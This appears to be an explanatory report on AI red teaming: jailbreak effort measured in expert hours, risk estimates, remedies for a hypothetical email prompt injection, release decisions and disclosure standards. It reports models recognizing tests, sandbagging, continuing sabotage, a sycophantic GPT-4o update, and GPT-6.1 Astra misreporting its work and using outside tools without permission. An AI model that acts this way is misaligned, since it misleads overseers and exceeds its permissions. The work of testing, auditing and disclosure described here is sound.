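Testers can nearly always break the strongest safeguards, so asking whether they can is no longer informative. AISI wrote in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests, in every system it had tested. In Kaur's terms, a team that breaks every system has the same rate for good and bad ones. AISI therefore also measures how long its experts need to break a system.

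In one comparison of two leading systems released six months apart, an expert took 10 minutes to get the first to comply with requests about biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. Both attacks worked about equally well, so a pass-or-fail result would have hidden a roughly 40-fold difference in effort.

Such gains don't necessarily extend to other products or harms. AISI found that some recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, and that models with strong protection against biological misuse were often much easier to break on other subjects. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break, and a model's resistance depended most on how much work the company had put into its defenses.

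AISI's more recent times are for jailbreaks that get models to help with hacking. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours in spring 2026 to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked. OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the ones AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

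OpenAI had also attacked GPT-5.6 with its own automated search, which used more than 700,000 hours of graphics processor time. The best universal jailbreak it found worked on 10.0% of a set of hacking tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. The 0% applies only to that one attack, whereas AISI's experts were looking for any attacks that worked and kept finding them. A company should report processor hours and expert hours separately because they aren't interchangeable.

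AISI's times also may not apply to ordinary attackers. When testing GPT-5.6, AISI could see how the filters classified each message, the reasoning of the model that checks for violations, and the exact wording of the rules. Real attackers have none of this information and would probably need longer. AISI also expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a jailbreak like the 7-hour one. But novices can copy a published jailbreak, so hours to break are a much better measure of the effort needed for the first successful attack than for later ones.

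The time one expert takes to succeed is also only one observation, and another expert might have needed two hours or twenty. If the experts give up before they succeed, a version of the rule of three applies to the hours they worked. Suppose the chance of a break is the same in every hour. After *T* hours without one, the testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, an average of less than about *T*/3 hours per break. The email company's ten testers worked 800 hours, so an average of 267 hours per break remains possible. At that rate, the ten professionals from the earlier example, with 9,600 hours, would almost certainly succeed.

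The assumption of a constant chance is doubtful, because testers improve as they get to know a system and also run out of ideas. Even so, the calculation gives readers a better sense of how much 800 hours of testing can show than a statement that the testers failed "despite extensive efforts". Attackers may also stop working at human speed. In February 2026, AISI announced that automated attacks had defeated some of the best-defended systems, whose safeguards had withstood long testing by people.

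### From hours to expected damage

Seven hours is a serious obstacle for someone who wants a single scam letter but a trivial one for someone planning a year-long attack. The 2025 example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, discussed earlier as a way of setting thresholds, shows how a developer could account for the attacker's plans in a four-step calculation.

1. Experts write a set of requests that a novice would need to make to cause the harm.

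2. Testers try to get each request answered. The developer scores every answer from 0 for no help to 1 for as much help as the unguarded model gives, and plots how many requests each tester has fulfilled against the time spent.

3. The developer adds the time that account bans would cost. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, because constant bans would slow down the main team and teach the developer less about the other safeguards. When the main team does something that would have led to a ban, the system tells them so and adds the extra time to their total.

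4. The developer adds the total delay to the time an attack would take with the unguarded assistant, as in the earlier example, and recalculates the attacker's chance of success.

The result depends on how long attackers are willing to keep trying. In this invented example, the safeguards double the time an attacker needs, so an attacker gets as far in 40 days with the guarded assistant as in 20 days with the unguarded one.

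| Attackers give up after | Share of attackers | Success without an assistant | With the unguarded assistant | With the guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 40 days | 30% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| 100 days | 10% | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| Average | | 0.6% | 2.8% | 0.8% |

With 20 attempts a year and $50 million of damage from each success, as in the earlier example, the expected yearly damage is $6 million without the assistant, $28 million with the unguarded assistant and $8 million with the guarded one. The unguarded assistant therefore adds $22 million a year and the guarded one adds $2 million. Nearly all the remaining danger comes from the few attackers who persist for 100 days, so the developer should estimate their number especially carefully.

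If a jailbreak becomes public and evasion suddenly takes no time, the added damage in this example rises towards $22 million a year. The rise is gradual because attackers still need weeks or months to carry out their plans. Clymer and colleagues simulated this and found that, with their example figures, the risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. Their hypothetical developer allows itself one month to respond, which would be enough in this case but far too long for a harm that takes only a few days to carry out.

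The estimate of risk rests on six assumptions:

- Attackers succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on the attempt.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The assistant affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unguarded assistant.
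- Attackers make a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from making more.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, but say that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error exaggerates the risk. This is easy for some assumptions. For example, a developer unsure how many requests a novice needs can assume a low number, which gives the safeguards fewer chances to cause delay. It's harder to see what a conservative version of the independence assumption would be. If one attacker shares a jailbreak with fifty others, all their chances of success rise together, and the number of attempts may rise too. A developer that exaggerates every risk may also restrict a harmless product, and Clymer and colleagues warn that such evaluations could be "crying wolf".

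The testers also have to stand in for the attackers. The safety case requires them to be more skilled on average than individual novices, to have at least the same resources, and to earn large sums for breaking the safeguards. They can't own shares in the company, since shareholders might prefer not to find anything. If the testers were bored or underpaid, they would take longer, and their slowness would count as evidence of safety in the calculation.

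### Models that recognize a test

Treating such a result as evidence of safety also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as it does in use. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues argued that this was reasonable because a model was unlikely to have hidden goals that involved helping novices cause large-scale harm, and because language models didn't seem able to fake good behavior reliably enough to get through safety testing. The first argument still seems sensible for that harm, but it wouldn't cover a model that misbehaves for reasons of its own. The second depends on how capable models are, so a developer needs to check it again for each new model.

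Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. The problem affects clean results more than failures, since a model may behave well only because it recognized the test. Misbehavior still shows that the model can misbehave, whether or not it recognized the test.

Evaluators can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it knows it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes tests in which AISI checked whether the model would sabotage research on AI safety. When the model worked on ordinary tasks, AISI confirmed no sabotage, but the model showed awareness that it was under evaluation in 3.2% of tests. In a second set of tests, where sabotage had already begun when the model took over, it showed this awareness in 9% and actively continued the sabotage in about 1%.

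Apollo Research found mentions of being tested for alignment in 16% of its samples from GPT-5.6, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI points out that this drop isn't necessarily an improvement. The newer model may recognize tests less often, or it may just write about recognizing them less often.

The difference greatly affects how the rule of three applies. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 16% of 520 attempts. The other 437 attempts still count, so the bound rises only from 0.57% to 0.68%. If the model silently recognizes all 520, the testers have learned nothing about how it behaves in use. The tests it recognizes may also be the most important ones, since an email asking for help with a nerve agent looks more like a test than one asking for a summary.

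A model that recognizes a test may misunderstand its purpose. In one of Apollo Research's assessments of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, GPT-5.6 was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of samples. A wrong guess might make a model behave better or worse than usual, so evaluators don't know which way to correct the results. In another assessment, Apollo Research gave the model a reason to answer questions incorrectly, and its accuracy didn't fall. This is some evidence against sandbagging, at least when the model is given that particular reason.

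As something like a positive control, AISI told models to underperform on purpose and checked whether its methods could detect this. On small models, a method that examines a model's internal activity worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while monitors that used only the model's output and reasoning became less accurate as the tasks got harder. Both kinds of method were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task, perhaps because deliberate failures are hard to tell from genuine mistakes.

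These results help in judging a search that AISI reported in the same document. AISI used an automated monitor to check more than 2,700 transcripts of earlier tests and found none in which a model wrote about intending to underperform, although in a few cases models noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently. If the transcripts were independent and the monitor never missed a case, this would rule out rates of such writing above about 0.11%. If the monitor caught only one case in ten, the bound would be about 1.1%. The search provides no bound on how often models underperform without writing about it, because the monitor could detect only written intent.

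## What was done about the findings?

When testers find a flaw, the product stays as dangerous as it was until someone acts on their report. A company that announces 60 findings has shown that its testers can find problems, but readers need to know what happened to each finding to judge the product.

### One finding, from report to closure

Suppose that on May 4 a tester reports that an email with hidden instructions made the email assistant forward a customer's mail to a stranger. A colleague repeats the attack 200 times on the same version and gets a leak 60 times, so the flaw is real and the attack works about 30% of the time. The company will need that rate to tell whether a repair worked. If the attack had worked only 2% of the time, 50 tries without a leak after the repair would be weak evidence of a fix, because there would be a 36% chance of that result even if the repair did nothing.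 It would take 149 tries without a leak to bring that chance below 5%.

The company grades the finding as severe because the attacker needs no account and can reach any customer whose address they know. The people who train the model, run the filters and maintain the mailbox connection could each assume that another team is dealing with it, so the company makes the head of the mailbox team responsible for the fix and sets a deadline of May 18. Feffer and colleagues also ask in their question bank how the company will evaluate the fix and what will hold the responsible person to account.

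The owner has several remedies to choose from:

- Training the model to ignore instructions in incoming mail could work against many wordings, but it takes weeks and may change other behavior.
- A filter for hidden instructions takes days, but may catch only wordings like the tester's.
- A confirmation step, in which the customer approves each forwarded message, limits the damage even when the trick works, unless customers approve without reading.
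- Removing the forwarding feature blocks this route completely, but honest customers lose the feature too.

Some remedies require substantial extra computing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Other remedies are ordinary engineering. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), an account of a workshop held that October, quotes Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon's AI security response team as saying that secure development practices would have prevented about half the vulnerabilities McIlvenny had seen in AI systems. This is one specialist's impression rather than a count, but it is a good reason to look for an ordinary engineering fix before retraining a model.

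### Retesting the repair

The owner picks the filter, and the testers send the original email another 200 times. Nothing leaks. This shows that the filter blocks that email, which an attacker can rewrite in a minute. The testers therefore run three more tests, with these invented results:

| Test | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| The original email leaks mail | 30% | 0% |
| Reworded versions leak mail | 28% | 4% |
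| Instructions hidden in an attachment leak mail | 25% | 24% |
| The assistant blocks a genuine email | 0% | 6% |

The filter works fairly well against new wordings but hardly at all against attachments, which its builders never saw during development. It also now causes customers to lose 6% of their genuine mail. If the company had repeated only the original attack, it would have reported a complete success.

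Similarly, after OpenAI blocked the best GPT-5.6 jailbreak from its own search, AISI's experts found new ones.

The owner loosens the filter so that genuine mail gets through and adds the confirmation step. The two measures may interact, so all four tests have to be run again. In a trial, customers approve one in eight of the forwarding requests that an attack produces, which reduces the success rate through attachments from 24% to 3%. At that rate, an attacker who sends such an email to 25 customers still has a 53% chance of leaking at least one customer's mail, if the attempts are independent.

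Whether 3% is acceptable depends on the limit the company set before testing. If the limit was 1%, the record might read:

*Mail leak through hidden instructions. Reported May 4, severe. Owner: head of the mailbox team. Filter added May 12, confirmation step May 18. Retested May 20: 3% of attacks through attachments still succeed, above our limit of 1%. We will release the assistant without forwarding and review this on August 1.*

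The record should separate flaws the company fixed from flaws it chose to leave unfixed. "We closed 57 of 60 findings" could count both kinds as closed, and the three still open could be the most serious.

### What happened in the six early cases

In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, outsiders could rarely tell what had been done about a finding. All six uncovered problematic or risky behavior, and none led to a decision not to release the model. The remedies ranged from concrete methods, such as training a language model jointly with the model attacking it, to purely conceptual ones. Companies often left out the specifics of their remedies when the model was publicly available. There was also no standard for reporting improvements, so it was often hard to tell whether a remedy had dealt with the risk.

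The absence of blocked releases from public reports is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems, because companies have more reason to write about models they release than about ones they abandon. Releasing a model after a good repair is also reasonable. The lack of evidence about repairs is harder to excuse, because a company can publish failure rates from before and after a repair without revealing the attack.

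### The GPT-4o update and GPT-6.1 Astra

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o although it felt slightly off to some expert testers. According to OpenAI's published account, staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the testers didn't flag it explicitly, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and later called its decision to release it "the wrong call".

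Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, thinks the biggest mistake was letting good results from automated evaluations and user trials overrule the testers who had talked to the model. That seems right, although the testers' warning was vague, and a company that cancelled a launch whenever a tester felt uneasy might never launch anything. Instead of cancelling the update, OpenAI could have delayed it for a few days, asked the testers what felt off, and written a test for it.

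OpenAI reacted quickly once the update was out. It completed the rollout on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then looked for the cause, and its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

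OpenAI also decided to add sycophancy tests to its release process and made deception one of the problems that could block a launch. It had previously used its deception tests more to track progress than to stop a release.

Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, published in The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October 2026, after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing, including about the model's honesty. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse in two respects. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

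The Associated Press initially described the decision as a delay, but *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model at all. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the company had to balance the model's greater persistence against its unauthorized behavior. It dealt with the findings by withdrawing the model and planned to work on the safety of future models instead. Its next model would still need testing for both faults.

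In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI gave good figures more weight than its testers' impressions. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the figures supported its researchers. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want and don't require anyone to attack it. The decision therefore shows that internal test results can stop a release at OpenAI, but not that a red team's objection would be enough by itself.

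It is also hard to tell how much the lesson of 2025 contributed to the change. Zeff describes the decision as rare and says it followed a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue. Beaumont notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day and that the industry was under new pressure over safety. OpenAI might have decided differently under less pressure. Nobody outside the company can work out from the phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" where the bar was.

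Companies can also slow a release down. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI couldn't rule out that the earlier GPT-6 Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Less than four weeks later it released the model, which did meet the critical threshold, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections. The tests changed the conditions of the release as well as its timing, which may be the most useful effect testing can have when a dangerous ability can't easily be removed, provided someone also tests the new protections.

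### Who can stop a release

Employees may hesitate to recommend blocking their employer's product, and outside testers usually have no power to block it. At the Stanford workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the testing nonprofit Humane Intelligence, objected that companies write their own tests and "grade themselves".

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides authority over severe risks among three bodies. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework commits OpenAI not to deploy a highly capable model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, but leadership decides whether that has happened. A tester who disagrees has to persuade the advisory group, which then has to persuade executives who have a commercial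 interest in releasing the model. Constantin reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so this arrangement may have changed.

A company could give testers more influence without giving them a veto. It could require any executive who overrules the red team's objection to a release to explain why in writing, and to send both the objection and the explanation to the board. The executive could still make a bad decision, but couldn't later claim that nobody had warned the company. For GPT-4o, this rule would at least have forced someone to ask what testers meant by "slightly off".

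### Testing and flaw reports after release

Some findings come only after a product's release. On September 28, 2026, 25 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI published an evaluation of the model's behavior in simulations. In the simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software or services that others depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A company needs a way to handle such results through the same process as its own testers' findings.

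It also needs to decide in advance what will trigger another test. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, one developer lists three triggers: the passage of time, a change to infrastructure or application code, and a change in the threat. The last is easy to forget because the product may not have changed. For example, after AISI announced its automated attacks on the best-defended systems in February 2026, a company whose safeguards had held in January would have had good reason to test them again.

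According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reassesses its model reports at least every six months and revises them when further training or new integrations change a model's abilities or risks. For serious incidents, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out detection and triage, then investigation, mitigation and response, and finally external reporting.

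Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. A bounty brings in people the company would not have thought to hire, but they will mostly look for the flaws that earn money. If the email company pays for mail leaks and not for bad medical summaries, it will hear much more about leaks. A month without reports might mean that the product is secure, that the reward is too small, or that hardly anyone tried. To interpret that result, readers need to know how many people took part and what they could earn.

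Outsiders who find a flaw outside a bounty program may not know whom to tell. At the Stanford workshop, Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that penetration testing has rules about whom to inform and when. In AI research, Carlini's own procedure was to write a paper and put it online. If the flaw is in a model that hundreds of businesses have built into their products, telling the developer doesn't warn the businesses. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, a group that works on the law of security research, said that legal protections for security testing need to explicitly cover tests for bias and harmful output. Otherwise, someone who reports a discriminatory hiring tool could face more legal risk than someone who reports a stolen password.

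Software companies have long used coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. At the workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a version for AI called coordinated flaw disclosure. It includes automated checks of reported flaws, a process for settling disputes, and a scope that changes as people find new uses for a system. The dispute process matters because a developer can claim that an offensive answer is intended behavior, which is harder to claim about a program that leaks passwords.

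*From bugs to bypasses*, published in September 2025 by AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explores how far vulnerability disclosure can be adapted to AI safeguards. The hardest part to adapt is probably the idea of a completed repair. A programmer can often correct the faulty line of code and show that the bug is gone, but a developer that blocks one jailbreak may leave many reworded versions working. The same jailbreak may also work on the model of a competitor that nobody has warned. The person who reported the jailbreak therefore needs a chance to try variations on the repaired system before the company closes the report.

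## What was published, and can an outsider check it?

If a company publishes only one sentence about its red teaming, readers can't tell whether it did careful work or just ran a script overnight. They need enough detail to judge the evidence, but the company has to provide it without teaching anyone how to attack the product.

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department, proposes a minimum for AI evaluations of every kind. Evaluators should publish:

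- the purpose of the evaluation and the uses it applies to
- the method, meaning what they measured and how
- the model or system they tested, with its settings
- the limits of the results, including the statistical uncertainty
- any conflicts of interest

Readers need the exact numbers of attempts and successful attacks to calculate the uncertainty in a reported rate. Suppose the company behind the email assistant reports that about 1% of attempts leaked mail. If it saw one leak in 100 independent attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 0.03% to 5.4%. If it saw 100 leaks in 10,000, the interval is 0.8% to 1.2%. The company already knows the number of leaks and the number of attempts, and can publish them without revealing anything sensitive.

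Kaur's template for reporting a clean result is much more demanding. It has 22 fields, which a company would fill in separately for each harm and each model. The fields include what counts as one trial, how many replies the testers collected per prompt, how strongly the results of related prompts correlate, and how often the procedure reports a problem in flawed systems and in acceptable ones. The company would also state the strongest claim that its test supports. If the company suspects that the failure is too rare for any feasible test to rule out, it would say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

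Kaur thinks companies already have the data for all of this. They certainly have the counts, but probably not the rate of false reports, which Kaur admits is hard to estimate. The template also has no field for the testers' skill and hours, or for repairs. A company that finds 22 fields too many could still put the essentials in a short paragraph:

*Ten paid testers with ordinary accounts spent 800 hours trying to make the May 20 version leak a customer's mail. Instructions hidden in attachments caused a leak in 6 of 200 attempts (3%, with a 95% interval of 1.1% to 6.4%). Our limit was 1%, so we removed the forwarding feature before release. We have not yet retested the assistant without it.*

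An attacker learns from this that attachments were a weak point, which is one reason to publish it only after removing the feature. It doesn't include the wording of the instructions, which readers don't need.

### Keeping the details from attackers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* sorts information from tests of biological risk, including red teaming, into three tiers. The brief reflects preliminary thinking among the forum's member AI companies.

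| Who may see it | What the forum places in this tier |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The research question, general methods, testers' background, models tested, harmless example tasks, main findings and limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and vetted researchers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, and ways of enhancing the model's abilities |
| Those who have to contain the risk, mainly the developer | Specific vulnerabilities, private test sets and training data |

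Information can move between tiers. A vulnerability might go to a wider group once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Many of the forum's experts wanted to publish techniques for enhancing the model, but there wasn't enough agreement to put them in the public tier. The forum suggests that a company could at least publish how many hours it spent enhancing the model. That is a useful compromise for red teaming, because the hours show how much effort the testers made and are of little use to an attacker.

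Withholding the entire threat model is more of a problem, since readers need part of it to judge whether the testers resembled the attackers. A company can say that it assumed the attacker was a lone biology graduate with $10,000 and six months, without disclosing the pathogen or the steps. For most ordinary harms, such as scam letters, it can publish the full threat model.

ISED divides the audience in much the same way, into the public, trusted actors and developers. It advises evaluators to withhold test sets with dangerous contents and any findings that would give attackers a playbook. Evaluators can instead describe how they built and checked the test set, and perhaps add synthetic examples. ISED also wants to keep test items out of the training data of later models, because training on them would make the test useless. Developers can even generate similar items from the published ones,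 so ISED thinks evaluators have to hold back a large share of a test set to reduce the problem substantially.

Both sets of advice leave a lot to the company's judgment. Under the forum's system, the right tier for many items, including example tasks and the main findings, can depend on the result. This makes sense for a dangerous flaw that nobody has fixed. But if companies publish reassuring results in detail and alarming ones only in outline, readers will get too favorable a picture, even when every decision to withhold was reasonable. A company could reduce this bias by listing all its planned tests beforehand and later marking the ones whose results it withheld.

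The forum also reports that some experts think companies should be more open than usual when they claim that a model *can't* do something dangerous. That seems right, because a clean result is harder for readers to interpret than a failure, and the company usually has less to hide when no attack has worked. The company may still want to keep the exact prompts private, since an attack that fails on one model can work on another.

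### What published reports leave out

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a more detailed reporting standard for benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They developed it with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM covers only how well a test is reported, so a company can get full marks for honestly describing a poor benchmark.

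STREAM doesn't cover red teaming, though McCaslin and colleagues say that red teaming and the evaluations STREAM does cover raise many of the same considerations. Most of its items have a fairly obvious counterpart in red teaming. The right-hand column below lists these counterparts, which extend the standard and are not part of it.

| STREAM item for a benchmark | Counterpart for red teaming |
|---|---|
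| Number of test questions | Number of independent trials, and the testers' hours |
| An example question and answer | An example attack and reply, without the working details |
| How graders scored answers, and how often they agreed | The judge's error rates |
| Exact model version and active safeguards | The same, plus tools and standing instructions |
| Techniques used to bring out the model's abilities | The testers' access, methods and pay |
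| Scores of human experts on the same questions | What testers achieve with a search engine, or against a system with a known flaw |
| Results that would disprove the conclusion | The pass mark, and the date on which the company set it |

Two other STREAM items need no adaptation. Under them, a company states how much time it allowed for interpreting the results before release and describes any notable disagreement about what they meant. If OpenAI had reported such disagreement for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, users would have known from the start that some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

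A red-teaming standard would also need items that STREAM lacks, such as what the testers did not try and what the company did about each serious finding.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM to grade the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that grading required some subjective judgment. To limit this, two people graded most of the tests separately, all three settled disagreements, and the companies' safety teams had a chance to object.

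The best reporting in any of the three documents fully met 8 of 23 criteria, partly met another 8 and failed 7. The reporting on individual tests met fewer. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. The best-reported test in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. None of the companies published an example question, fully described how it had tried to bring out the model's abilities, or stated concretely what result would have changed its conclusion.

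The gaps could change how a reader understood the results. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues looked up the scores of human experts and found that the model had beaten them on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six. A reader who knew only that the model was somewhat better than earlier ones would have had little idea that it performed at an expert's level.

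In the o3 report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer from several. When the test's makers required them to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI disclosed the format it used, and the makers published their recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so this was hardly concealment. But a reader without access to a virology benchmark couldn't have known that the easier format might obscure a difference between the models.

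These companies were among the most open at the time, so the results probably make the industry of 2025 look more open than it was. All three reports also came out before STREAM, and the comparison left out their red teaming.

There is less evidence about how red teaming is reported. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. Anthropic gave both numbers for Claude 2, reporting four harmful responses to 328 prompts. None of the nine disclosures gave enough information to account for related prompts that succeed or fail together. Kaur has left the full audit for a separate paper, so others can't check it yet.

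Feffer and colleagues found that three of their six cases included published examples. Examples let readers judge for themselves whether an output was harmful, which a count can't do. But they don't replace the count, so companies should publish both.

### When an outsider sees more than the public

Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone can't establish trust, because many details should stay confidential and take expertise to interpret. Other industries usually solve this with independent auditors, who examine the private evidence and publish a conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues recommend a small version of this for hazardous details, in which the developer shows the details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and prints that body's statement in its own report.

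METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on catastrophic risk. The reports draw on far more than red teaming, but METR's reviews show how much an outside check can add. For its March 2026 review, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR doesn't always endorse the company's reasoning. In its May review, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

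Anthropic published its next report, a 186-page document, in August. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating by claiming that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards are likely to limit much of the remaining danger.

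Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had the internal version of the report and no other private evidence, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and to the training meant to align the models.

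METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Any clean result has this problem when nobody knows how often the test detects what it is looking for. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version could therefore have agreed with METR about the overall risk and still trusted the monitoring too much.

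That difference will matter more as models improve. If the risk is low because the safeguards work, it may stay low for a more capable model, but if it is low because the model can't do much harm, the next model may need a new argument. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its analysis that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings and let the findings lapse when those assumptions no longer hold, which would suit this finding well.

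Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. It commented on the draft, and Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response without changing any of their conclusions.

METR had much better access for its next assessment, which examined how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, but the assessment was harder for outsiders to check. METR saw a private version of the risk report and extensive other data. It published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

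METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate concern, and METR could still share its main conclusions freely, but readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust.

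METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It had used a shorter method in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A statement at the top of that report says that the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes it. Any outside tester could add such a statement, and readers should wonder about a report that lacks one.

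In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks the enthusiasm for auditing is premature. She points out that companies don't make standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. On this view, the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment.

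The November assessment gives this argument some support. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. If the people with access are unsure what the evidence means, the obvious next step is to show it to more people. An auditor's word is a much better substitute for the evidence when the question is simple. If METR confirmed that 6 of 200 attempts had leaked a customer's mail, readers would gain little from seeing the logs.

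### What regulators receive

The law now requires some reporting too, but regulators get more of it than the public does. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to carry out adversarial testing and describe it in detail in technical documentation, which the EU's AI Office, but not the public, can request.

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories give the AI Office a model report, normally before release, with their evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection keeps a company from picking flattering examples. The public gets at most a summary, and only so far as publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Signatories can leave out commercially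 sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives the public a firmer right to information about a narrower set of risks. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must, when they release such a model, publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law would therefore not require even a very large developer to publish a test of whether its email assistant leaks one customer's mail.

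Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, public safety or security. If they do, they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. The state's Office of Emergency Services also receives summaries of the largest developers' risk assessments for models they use internally, usually every three months. Those summaries are exempt from public records requests.

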